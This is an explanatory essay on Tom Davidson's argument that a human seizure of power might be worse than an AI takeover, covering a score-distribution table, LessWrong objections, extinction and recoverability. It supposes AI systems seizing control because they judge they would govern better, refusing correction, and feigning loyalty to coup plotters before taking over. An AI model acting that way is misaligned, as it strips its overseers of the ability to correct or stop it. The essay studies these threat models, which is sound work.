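Here μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of z.

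| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Share who would seize power | Average score of those who would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |

The AIs in this example are better than the humans on average, but the AIs that take over are worse than the humans who do.

Davidson doubts that a single cut-off describes the situation. Whether an agent seizes power may depend less on its long-term goals than on whether it respects laws and lets others correct it. An AI could care about human welfare and still take control because it thought it would govern better. A takeover would then be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but only moderate evidence that it had bad values. If the two traits were unrelated, AIs that seized power in the example would still average 1, and humans who did would average 0.

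He also thinks that humans who seize power would tend to be especially bad ones, with traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Such people may be sadistic or want revenge, which he considers less likely in an AI. He admits that a secure and very rich dictator would have fewer practical reasons to hurt people. He expects an AI ruler to be more competent and so to make fewer mistakes, though a human who took an AI's advice could avoid those mistakes too.

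Much of this depends on AIs continuing to resemble the ones Davidson knew in January 2025. He acknowledges that future systems may learn mostly from tasks scored by software, which reward getting things done more than kindness. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 makes this worry more concrete, because it also seems to have been about scores.

### What the answer depends on

Readers who discussed Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong disagreed first about how hard it is to give AIs good values. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, thought Davidson was right only if this is easy, and he expected newer training methods to make it harder. Others raised the familiar objection that an AI's good behaviour before a takeover would reveal little about its values. Davidson replied to one sceptic that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would probably stay kind even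 if it knew it had complete power over someone.

Readers also disagreed about extinction. One argued that an AI would be much more likely to kill everyone than a human ruler would be, because almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, and even a tyrant usually wants people to love or fear him. Another answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a dictator with advanced AI might prefer artificial companions who were funnier and more attractive than people. No ruler has ever had that option, so there is no historical evidence of how many would take it.

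Human rule might also be easier to recover from. A dictator can die or change his mind, and any survivors could then build something better, whereas extinction is permanent. But an AI might help him live indefinitely and protect himself from assassins. In that case, human rule would be easier to recover from only if he remained open to persuasion.

The comparison also depends on what a person most wants to avoid. Someone who most fears extinction has a reason to prefer a human ruler, unless they agree that dictators would replace people with machines. Someone more afraid of deliberate cruelty may prefer an indifferent AI, even if it kills them. Someone who objects to living under anyone's uncontrolled power has the same objection to both.

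A human coup that relies on AI might turn into an AI takeover. According to a participant in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, anyone who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust it to seize power for them, and could not easily use humans to keep it under control. If the AI was only pretending to be loyal, the plotters would have removed everyone who might have stopped it.
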